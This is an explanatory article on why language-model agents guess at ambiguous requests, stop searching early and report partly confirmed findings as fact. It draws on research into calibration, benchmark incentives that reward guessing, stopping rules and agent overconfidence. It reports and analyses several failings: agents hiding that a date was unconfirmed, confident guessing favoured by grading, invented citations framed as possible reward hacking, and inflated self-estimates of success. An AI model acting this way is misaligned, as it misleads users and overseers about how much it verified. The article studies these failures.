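# How AI agents fail to notice what they do not know: unchecked assumptions, stopping too soon and certainty from partial evidence

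## What it means for an agent not to know what it does not know

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a search engine or a database and reading the results. People use agents to research questions, write software and handle office work. At every step, the agent has to judge whether it knows enough to go on, should ask the user something, or should stop and answer. Agents often misjudge this, guessing at details missing from their instructions, ending searches too soon, and reporting partly confirmed findings as settled.

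In an invented example, a user asks an agent, "What year did Marlow Instruments start trading?" Two companies have that name. One, in Leeds, makes water-quality sensors, and the other, in Ohio, makes guitar pedals. The agent searches for the name and opens the top result, a business directory's entry for the Leeds firm. The entry reads "2011 (unconfirmed)". The agent replies that Marlow Instruments started trading in 2011.

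That short run contains three errors. The agent assumed the name meant the Leeds firm without checking or telling the user, which is a *premature assumption*. It stopped at the first matching page, although the firm's filing in the national company register was a few results further down, which is *premature stopping*. It also dropped the word "unconfirmed", and so presented partial evidence to the user as fact. Fixing one of these errors doesn't fix the others. An agent that reads ten more pages about the sensor maker ends up with a solid date for what may be the wrong company. An agent that asks which Marlow the user means can still stop at the directory. A hedge ("one directory gives 2011, and I found no confirmation") makes the report accurate, but the user still has to find the date.

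The answer might also be right. Perhaps the user did want the Leeds firm, and it did open in 2011. The reply would still be an *underverified answer*, which is an answer, right or wrong, that has at least one requirement with no support in the evidence. Anyone who grades only final answers would mark it correct.

(Premature stopping has nothing to do with "early stopping" in machine learning, where engineers halt a model's training once its performance on held-out data stops improving. The agent here has finished training and is at work on somebody's task.)

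### Gaps the agent can name and gaps it cannot

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary code that wraps around the model, builds its prompts and runs its tool calls. The two work in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and a request for a tool; the harness carries out the request and puts the result into the model's next prompt; the model reasons again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer in place of another request, or when the harness cuts it off.

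The full record of one run is a *trajectory*. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, write it as a sequence of turns. Each turn before the last contains reasoning, a search and the evidence it returned, written ⟨r, s, e⟩, and the last contains reasoning and an answer, written ⟨r, a⟩. The model decides to stop by producing an *a* when it could have produced another *s*. No separate part of the system checks whether the evidence was enough unless somebody builds one.

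Two trajectories of the Marlow task could end in the same reply. In one, the agent notes in its reasoning before the answer that "there seem to be two firms with this name; the user probably wants the Leeds one". In the other, the Ohio firm never comes up. The first agent has a known gap, because it could say what is missing if asked before it answered, while the second has an unnoticed gap.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on whether models can assess and regulate their own thinking. It distinguishes two terms from psychology, *monitoring* (forming a judgement about one's own uncertainty or progress) and *control* (changing course because of that judgement). An agent that does not notice a gap in its knowledge has failed at monitoring, while one that names the gap and then ignores it has failed at control. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026)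 found that failures of control do occur, as agents rarely use their own judgements of search results to decide when to stop. The two failures need different remedies. A reminder to look out for ambiguity could help the agent that missed the Ohio firm, but the agent that saw both firms needs a reason, or a rule, to act on what it saw.

However, a model's failure to mention a gap in its written reasoning is only weak evidence that it didn't register the gap. Liu and colleagues describe work in which a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal signals, improved decisions about when to use a tool. Some models may therefore hold usable information about their own limits that they neither write down nor use in their decisions. It is safest to call a gap "unnoticed" only in the sense that the agent can't report it when asked.

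Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that an agent still needs to know what it knows, even if it can look anything up. With tools, the model no longer has to store every fact, but this creates a control problem, because the agent must decide when to search, what to believe when sources conflict, and when to stop. For example, the Marlow agent could have opened the register filing with one click, but it did not realize that it needed the filing.

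### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties of an agent's confidence are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual success: of all the claims an agent makes at 70%, about 70% should turn out true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to the cases that succeed than to the cases that fail, whatever the average level. (Liu and colleagues call it metacognitive sensitivity.)

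Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks, and each gets six right and four wrong.

| | Confidence on the six successes | Confidence on the four failures | Average confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 95% | 85% | 91% | 60% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help tell good answers from bad. Yona and colleagues use the same case, a constant confidence of 0.6, to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. Agent B is badly overconfident, yet its confidence separates its successes from its failures without error. Measurements of language models also find overconfidence more often than underconfidence.

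The usual score for discrimination is the AUROC, the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Here, 6 successes and 4 failures make 24 pairs. Agent A ties on all 24 and scores 12/24, or 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Agent B has higher confidence in the success in every pair and scores 1.0. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses two responses, one right and one wrong, to argue in both directions that the properties are logically independent.

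Discrimination matters more for deciding when to keep working. A harness with the rule "search again if confidence is below 90%" would send Agent B back to only the four tasks it had failed. No threshold would help with Agent A, because any rule would send back all ten tasks or none. Calibration matters more to the person reading the answers, who would see Agent B report 85% confidence in four answers that were all wrong.

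When a model's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, reducing errors also means withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers questions from memory and gets 25% of them wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71, a fairly typical value in published work. To cut its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Telling a model to say when it is unsure can therefore lose many correct answers, at least if being unsure means staying silent.

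Shao and colleagues use "calibration" differently, to mean that an agent answers when, and only when, its evidence is good. This describes the agent's behaviour, so an agent could be calibrated in this sense without ever stating how confident it is.

### Too little evidence and too much searching

Judging whether an agent stopped too soon requires a standard for how much information is enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines one for question answering. Retrieved text is sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so text that passes can still be wrong, such as a page that clearly states a mistaken date.

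Joren and colleagues require that a text that could support several answers also contain the information needed to choose between them. In their example, the question is which country a man called Ali lives in, and all we know from the text is that he lives in Paris. That isn't enough, because Paris could be in France or in Texas. It would be enough if the text also included the fact that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

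By that rule the directory entry for Marlow Instruments is insufficient, because nothing in it settles which Marlow the user wants. But if the entry had given 2011 without the word "unconfirmed", a rater who saw only the question and that page would probably pass it. Like the agent, the rater would not know about the Ohio firm, and it would have no way to find out. Even good automatic checks of sufficiency have this limit. The best model that Joren and colleagues tried as a rater agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, but those labels were also based on the question and the text supplied. Whether evidence is sufficient therefore always depends on the stated standard.

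A correct answer does not show that the model had enough evidence. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Models can draw on what they learned in training, or guess correctly.

Shao and colleagues grade the evidence at each turn more finely. It earns one point for being clear and one for being sufficient, so it is poor (0), partial (1) or good (2). Their ideal agent always answers when the evidence scores 2 and never when it scores lower. Answering at a lower score is overconfidence, and holding back at 2 is overcaution. A single habit can produce both errors, since an agent that always searches five times will stop too soon on hard questions and too late on easy ones.

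An agent that never finds good evidence should abstain, which means declining to answer or act because it does not know enough. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) counts three kinds of reply as *abstention*: saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, and offering partial information without committing to an answer.

Their main subject is *over-searching*, which means continuing to search when further results cannot improve the answer. They measure it over many questions because, in a single run, a model may be right for the wrong reasons or switch between correct and incorrect answers. Over-searching shows up as accuracy that levels off while resource use keeps rising. OpenAI's o4-mini was most accurate on answerable questions when allowed about seven searches, out of a maximum of nineteen.

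The waste is a smaller problem than the failure to abstain when a question can't be answered. Across nine models, adding a search tool raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of proper abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Abstention was rarest on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where the asker could mean the country or the US state. The Marlow question is of this type. No web page records which company the user had in mind, so it is better for the agent to ask than to run thirty searches to find out.

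### Mistakes, bluffs and lies

An agent can be wrong without any of these failures. If the Marlow agent had settled which firm the user wanted, read the register filing, and passed on a year that a clerk had mistyped, it would have given a false answer despite doing its work properly. Yona and colleagues similarly propose to reserve "hallucination" for errors stated confidently, without suitable qualification, and they call it an "honest mistake" when a model is genuinely confident and wrong. Their test is whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence. Agents need a second test, whether that confidence matches the evidence they collected. An agent that is certain after reading one directory page, and words its answer that way, would pass the first test and fail the second.

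Deception is different again. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as knowingly stating a falsehood, and tests for it by comparing what a model states under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise separates dishonesty (stating something the system "believes" to be false) from incompetence (stating something false that it assesses as true). It adds that honesty has no workable definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. The Marlow agent would presumably also answer 2011 to a neutral question, so it has not lied.

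In a middle case, an agent writes "I could not confirm this date" in its reasoning but states the date without qualification in its answer. The agent does not believe the date is false, so by these definitions it is not lying. But it knew it had not confirmed the date and kept that from the user, which misleads the user about how much it checked.

### The human precedents

Doctors also make errors of this kind. In medicine, *premature closure* means failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a death, and found that premature closure was the most common cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was an uncommon one.

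That study worked backwards from records and interviews. Researchers have usually inferred premature closure without measuring it, as Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They gave 58 medical students twelve written cases, some containing a salient but misleading detail. When the detail came early, the students' average accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11 out of 1, and they spent less time per word on the case. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 and reading time did not differ reliably. These results fit premature closure, but Al Essa and colleagues concede that the students may instead have read on only to confirm their first idea. The researchers had also told the students to work fast and that first impressions are often correct.

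Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss another, an effect called *satisfaction of search*. The name comes from a 1960s theory that they feel satisfied and stop looking. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), that theory went untested for about thirty years and then did poorly, since radiologists in an early test spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. Other theories held that the first find biases radiologists towards looking for similar targets, or that it uses up attention and memory. Cognitive scientists adopted the neutral name "subsequent search misses".

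Later evidence has given the old theory some support again. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid faint faces in pictures of forests and asked 60 people without medical training to find them. Participants spotted a hard-to-see face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% when an easy one was also present. When they missed the hard face, they searched for 12.8 seconds if they had already found the easy one and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. A small sample of 18 radiologists showed the same pattern of misses.

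About sixty years after the theory appeared, researchers still haven't settled how much of the effect comes from stopping early, and people who apply these terms to machines will probably face the same difficulty. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure in a model purely by behaviour, as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty. One of its measures is whether a model still picks an option on a multiple-choice question after the researchers have removed the correct one. A model may do this without having formed an initial diagnosis or abandoned any alternatives. It might commit because its training rewarded guessing more than admitting ignorance, which has little to do with a radiologist's attention or a student's hurry. The shared term means only that the outputs look alike, so it isn't evidence that the causes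 are the same or that a remedy for doctors will work on agents.

The experimental designs carry over better than the explanations. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) varied the order in which agents saw evidence, much as Al Essa and colleagues varied the position of the misleading detail. Early evidence influenced the final answers more when agents had to search for themselves than when they received the full evidence. But the searching agents also had to use tool calls and might never open some documents, so the comparison doesn't show whether they clung to a first impression or saw less of the evidence.

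## Why theory expects agents to guess and to stop too soon

Some of these errors may come from the way developers train and test language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident guessing to both stages of a model's training. It argues that *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, produces errors for statistical reasons. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model to make it more helpful and accurate, and the paper argues that right-or-wrong tests then favour models that guess over models that admit ignorance. Older results from decision theory and logic help to explain why an agent might also stop searching early or overlook a possibility.

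### Errors left over from pretraining

It is natural to blame a model's false statements on false training data, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated pretrained model would make errors even if its training text contained none. The proof compares writing with a simpler task, labelling. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and split them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then make up a quiz in which half the items come from the training text, so that they are all valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. An item counts as labelled "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as labelled "error" otherwise. For every model,

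error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last two terms are often small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the items it labels valid and the share of the training text those items make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is larger, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions. A model that can't distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones will therefore generate false ones too.

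How often this happens depends on the kind of fact. Spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns that a model can learn. For facts without such patterns, Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower limit on a pretrained model's error rate, equal to the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts seen once are a proxy for facts not seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because capitals appear many times in the training text.

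A finished product can still avoid hallucinating, for example by looking up a fixed list of questions in a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The rule about facts seen once doesn't explain every hallucination. Models are notorious for making up book and article references, although most publications are mentioned in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network is a worse place to store exact titles than a database.

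### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for that. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and none if it abstains, so answering gives the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Even guessing someone's birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Guessing also has the higher expected score when a model has a search engine but the search turns up nothing.

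Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies out of ten, and its instructions may lead it to rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. In SWE-bench, one of the nine, models try to fix real software problems, and a model that reports that it could not find a fix scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. These scores matter even if developers don't train on the tests, because developers use the scores to choose between training methods and between models.

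The *Nature* version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which suggests that GPT-5-mini knew at least as much.

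Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" still scores 0, answering is worth

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To put the break-even point at some chosen confidence t, set L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, that gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 75% it expects exactly 0, and at 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

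Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the SAT, the US college admissions test, used to do it. Kalai and colleagues also want to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when it isn't. They want these penalties in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because special hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, with and without a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On ordinary accuracy, all four models looked worse with the method, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. These results support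 the claim about developers' incentives, since a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. They are weaker evidence that models know when to abstain, because at penalties of 3 and 9 all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to everything.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

A model could abstain more under such a rule just because the prompt mentions abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated this effect from that of the threshold in twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention further, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage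 points. The rate had little room to rise from 93%, but it also barely changed in four other models that abstained on only 38–66% of questions.

Moon also told each model the probability that its proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it, so the model didn't have to judge its own accuracy. The small models still hardly responded to the threshold. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond, but their abstention rates changed by less than four points when they had to judge their own answers.

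*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar disconnect. As the stated penalty rose, models' reported confidence stayed the same, as it should. But they kept answering, and their scores on difficult question sets fell far below zero. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did better, and in all but one case abstained more as the threshold rose.

None of this refutes the argument about incentives, which concerns what developers reward and select over time. But stating a penalty in the prompt is not enough to make a model weigh its confidence against it. Training with the penalty might be, and researchers have tried that with mixed results.

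### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind these models, must always produce a continuation of the text, and they argue that it has no internal state that registers whether it knows a fact. Rewarding it for admitting ignorance would then teach it to say "I don't know" where that sounds right, whether or not it is true. Their evidence is a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks each claim against a structured database and blocks the ones that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers.

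I think the strong form of this objection fails. "I don't know" is itself a continuation, so the question is whether anything inside the model can signal when to write those words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined four models and found that a calibrated measure of their confidence predicted when they would abstain. That measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63–0.75, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.53–0.60 for the confidence the models stated in words.

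Moon found that even models that ignored the stated threshold had weak but usable information about which of their answers were right. Moon asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the result using questions with known answers, and kept only answers with an estimated chance of being correct above 50%. This kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right, compared with 35–61% when the models had to answer everything. The adjustment could fail on a different set of questions. The Licensing Oracle's success shows that an outside check works where a good database exists, but not that better incentives are useless.

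A more practical objection is that benchmarks are only one of the incentives to guess. Xing, an academic writing for *The Conversation*, argues that users want confident answers and that checking whether a model is sure enough takes extra computing. Developers might therefore keep building models that guess even if every leaderboard changed its rules.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models another such pressure mathematically. In the model, an evaluator who knows only part of the truth compares responses and picks the one that seems better informed. A system with no real information does best by imitating one that has it. In the simplest version, its made-up answers have exactly the same overall distribution as true answers, so they don't look odd in aggregate. Human raters create this kind of pressure whenever they choose between two answers that they can't fully check, and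 penalizing *detected* errors would not remove it.

### When another check is worth its cost

An agent can usually look for more evidence instead of answering or abstaining. The standard rule in decision theory is to gather more evidence only if its expected value is greater than its cost. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies this rule to document review and stresses that the value and the cost need a common unit. In its example, reading a document costs £5 of an analyst's time and finding a relevant one saves £200 in litigation, so reading the next document is worthwhile if it has more than a 2.5% chance of being relevant.

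Now suppose that an agent has an answer that is right with probability 0.7, and that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A check costs 0.02. It always reveals an error, never flags a right answer, and lets the agent repair half of the errors it reveals. Stopping now is worth 0.70. Checking first is worth

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.83,

so the agent should check. But suppose the agent believes that its answer is 98% likely to be right. By its own reckoning, stopping is worth 0.98, and checking is worth 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.97. It stops, and loses 0.13 on average. This agent isn't lazy, and it has applied the rule correctly. Its overconfidence alone produced the early stop.

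With these numbers, any belief above 96% has that effect. The document-screening paper notes that stopping is certainly right once perfect information would be worth no more than its cost. At 98%, the agent would see no reason to run even a perfect check that repaired every error, because it would expect the check to gain 0.02 and cost 0.02. With the true error rate of 30%, the same check would gain 0.30.

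Penalties for wrong answers change this calculation as well, because an agent that finds an error it can't repair can now abstain and avoid the penalty:

| Chance of being right | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of stopping | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (true) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 98% (believed) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 98% (believed) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 98% (believed) | 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

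With a penalty of only 1 for a wrong answer, the agent checks its answer even though it is as overconfident as before. Right-or-wrong grading thus discourages checking as well as abstaining, because an error the agent could have caught scores no lower than a blank.

The same rule makes an agent search too much when it has too little confidence. If an answer is 99% likely to be right but the agent puts it at 70%, it will run a check that carries a penalty of 0.02 for a benefit of 0.005. An agent that looks only one step ahead can also miss useful steps. To find a company's founding date, for example, it may need the registration number before it can open the right filing. The number itself gives no information about the date, so an agent that values each step separately would never look it up.

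### What an empty search proves

An agent also has to decide what to conclude when it finds nothing. Suppose a user asks whether the Marlow Instruments in Leeds has ever recalled a sensor. Before searching, the agent gives a 50% chance that a recall notice exists, and its search would find an existing notice 60% of the time. The search comes back empty. That happens 40% of the time if there is a notice and always if there is none, so the chance that a notice exists is now

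(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.20/0.70 ≈ 0.29.

This is still more than one in four. If three independent searches fail, the 0.4 becomes 0.4³ = 0.064, and the chance falls to 0.032/0.532, or about 0.06. Searches are independent if each has a 60% chance of finding the notice, whatever happened to the others. Searches of a regulator's database, the trade press and the company's own website might be close to independent. If an agent sends the same query to the same search engine three times and gets the same pages each time, the second and third failures were certain after the first, and the chance stays at 0.29. Rewording the query would leave the chance somewhere between 0.06 and 0.29.

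A trajectory with three empty searches can therefore look thorough but provide little evidence that the notice does not exist. The agent also needs a fairly accurate estimate of how reliable its search is. If it believes the search would find an existing notice 95% of the time, a single failure lowers its probability that the notice exists to 5%, about what three independent searches would justify. The result also depends on how likely the notice was to exist before the search. If that probability was 90%, one empty search with a 60% hit rate lowers it only to 78%.

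In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described the *closed-world assumption*, the rule that anything a database does not record is false. It works well for an airline's timetable because the airline lists all its flights, so if the timetable shows no flight to Oslo on Sunday, there is none. In the calculation above, the rule amounts to assuming a hit rate of 100%, so one empty search lowers the chance from 0.5 to zero. The *open-world assumption* instead treats a missing record as unknown. It suits the web, where no one guarantees that the pages are complete or that a search engine will find them.

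If an agent runs one web search, finds nothing and replies "Marlow has never recalled a sensor", it has applied the closed-world rule in an open world. It could accurately say "I found no recall notice in the trade press". The firmer claim could be justified if the law required every recall to appear in a public register and the agent had searched that register properly. So the agent has to know which of its sources are complete, and search results rarely include that information.

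### Possibilities that never came up

These calculations assume that the agent has thought of each possibility. The agent in the original Marlow example had not thought of the Ohio firm. It might have given 80% to 2011 and divided the remaining 20% among other years, but all of those would be years in which the *Leeds* firm could have started trading. However carefully it divided the 100%, it would have given the Ohio firm no probability.

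Logicians and economists call this *unawareness*. In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern distinguished implicit from explicit belief. An agent implicitly believes everything that follows from its other beliefs, but it explicitly believes a statement only if it is also aware of that statement. In the 1990s Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini defined being unaware of something as not knowing it and not knowing that one does not know it.

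Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998 that the usual way of modelling knowledge has no room for this. The usual model lists all the possible states of the world, and an agent knows whatever is true in every state that it has not ruled out. They asked for three plausible conditions:

- An agent that is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
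- An agent never knows that it is unaware of some particular thing.
- An agent that is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose an agent is unaware of the Ohio firm, and call that fact U. The third condition implies that the agent is unaware of U, and the first then implies that it does not know that it doesn't know U. But the second condition makes "the agent does not know U" true in every state on the list, and in the usual model an agent knows anything that is true in every state. The agent therefore knows that it doesn't know U, which contradicts what the first condition implied. An agent in such a model can't be unaware of anything, though it can be uncertain about anything on its list.

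Calibration tests can also fail to account for answers the agent hasn't considered. Suppose an agent considers a few answers to each question, gives its favourite a probability of 80%, and is right 80% of the time when the true answer is among them. It will appear perfectly calibrated on a test that always includes the true answer in a list of options. But if the agent has to make its own list in real tasks, and leaves out the true answer 30% of the time, its favourite will be right only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. The agent could reserve some probability for answers it hasn't thought of, but to decide how much, it needs a record of how often it has missed the true answer before, because it can't work this out from the answers on its list.

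### From the arguments to actual models

These arguments all describe what a calculating agent would do, but a language model may not calculate this way. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* found that agents rarely act on their own judgements of the evidence, so an agent could have accurate beliefs and still stop at the wrong moment. We also can't identify the cause from the behaviour alone. An agent that gives up after one search may have been overconfident in its answer or its search engine, or it may never have thought of the alternative. It may also know that its answer is 70% likely to be right, but behave as though another check lowered the value of the outcome by 0.20 rather than 0.02. Checking would then be worth 0.65 to it, less than the 0.70 from stopping.

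The theorem about pretraining also leaves out premature assumptions about what a user wants. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it doesn't cover this case or the choice between two companies called Marlow. The argument about grading does apply to these cases, because when a test gives no credit for a clarifying question, a model scores better by guessing what the user meant than by asking.

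It is harder to establish whether rewards caused the guessing in any existing model. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied twelve versions of open models from different stages of training and found that the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made the post-trained versions invent far more of them, while the three base models invented fewer. These results roughly fit the incentive account.

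But before running the study, Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase invention most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. The models may have just learned to follow instructions, and so to supply citations when asked, whether or not they know any. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward causes the inventions would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

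## Whether models can judge their own limits

In the earlier calculation, an agent skipped a worthwhile check because it put its chance of being right at 98% when the true figure was 70%. Real agents can misjudge themselves by more than that. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three leading models from late 2025 judge their own fixes to software problems. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its fixes a 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

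Researchers disagree about the cause. A model may have no internal signal that distinguishes the tasks it will fail from the ones it will solve, or it may have one but make little use of it when it reports its confidence or decides what to do.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. For each model, one run attempted each task, and separate runs of the same model estimated its chance of success. These estimators could read the code but not change it. One saw only the task and the existing code, another saw the record of the working agent's steps when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and a third saw the finished code change. The study measured how well a model judges the work of another run of the same model, which isn't quite the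 same as an agent doubting its own work.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

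All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although the later estimators had more information. But with 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the study can't rule out that there was no difference. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals are 0.49–0.78 and 0.42–0.67. All three results favor the earlier estimates, but that would happen one time in eight if each direction were decided by a coin toss.

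Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the estimator from how hard the task is. In one example, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the estimator gave it a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine. The estimator that saw the patch noted that the logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. One chosen example can't establish the explanation, but the pattern resembles premature closure in doctors.

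The estimates made during the work fell steadily. Claude's average went from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's from 67% to 63% to 47%. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones, which suggests that its growing doubt was not a response to trouble. At the last checkpoint, GPT-5.2-Codex's average was fairly close to its true success rate, but its AUROC was only 0.53, so a harness that stopped its low-confidence runs would have stopped successful and failing runs at almost the same rate. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

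### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that instructed the estimator to look for problems in a finished patch, such as unusual inputs that the patch would mishandle, before giving its estimate. In one task, a patch for the library catalogue Open Library added an identifier to the list of fields that the site fetches. The patch failed, but the estimator had given it an 85% chance of success under the ordinary prompt. Under the bug-finding prompt, the estimator went on to read the code that assembles the output, found that this code would still leave the identifier out, and lowered the chance to 25%.

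The new prompt lowered the average estimates to about 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. These estimates were still far too high, and each review cost more than twice as much.

Lower estimates improve calibration whenever most patches fail, even if the reviewer has learned nothing about any particular patch. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates on working and failing patches. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount on both, 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, and its AUROC did not improve. A simple formula that maps stated confidence to observed success rates, without using the code, calibrated the ordinary reviews much better. The average gap between confidence and success was 0.01 with the formula and 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt.

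Searching for bugs may have helped the other two models tell working patches from failing ones. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The difference between working and failing patches was not statistically significant for either model.

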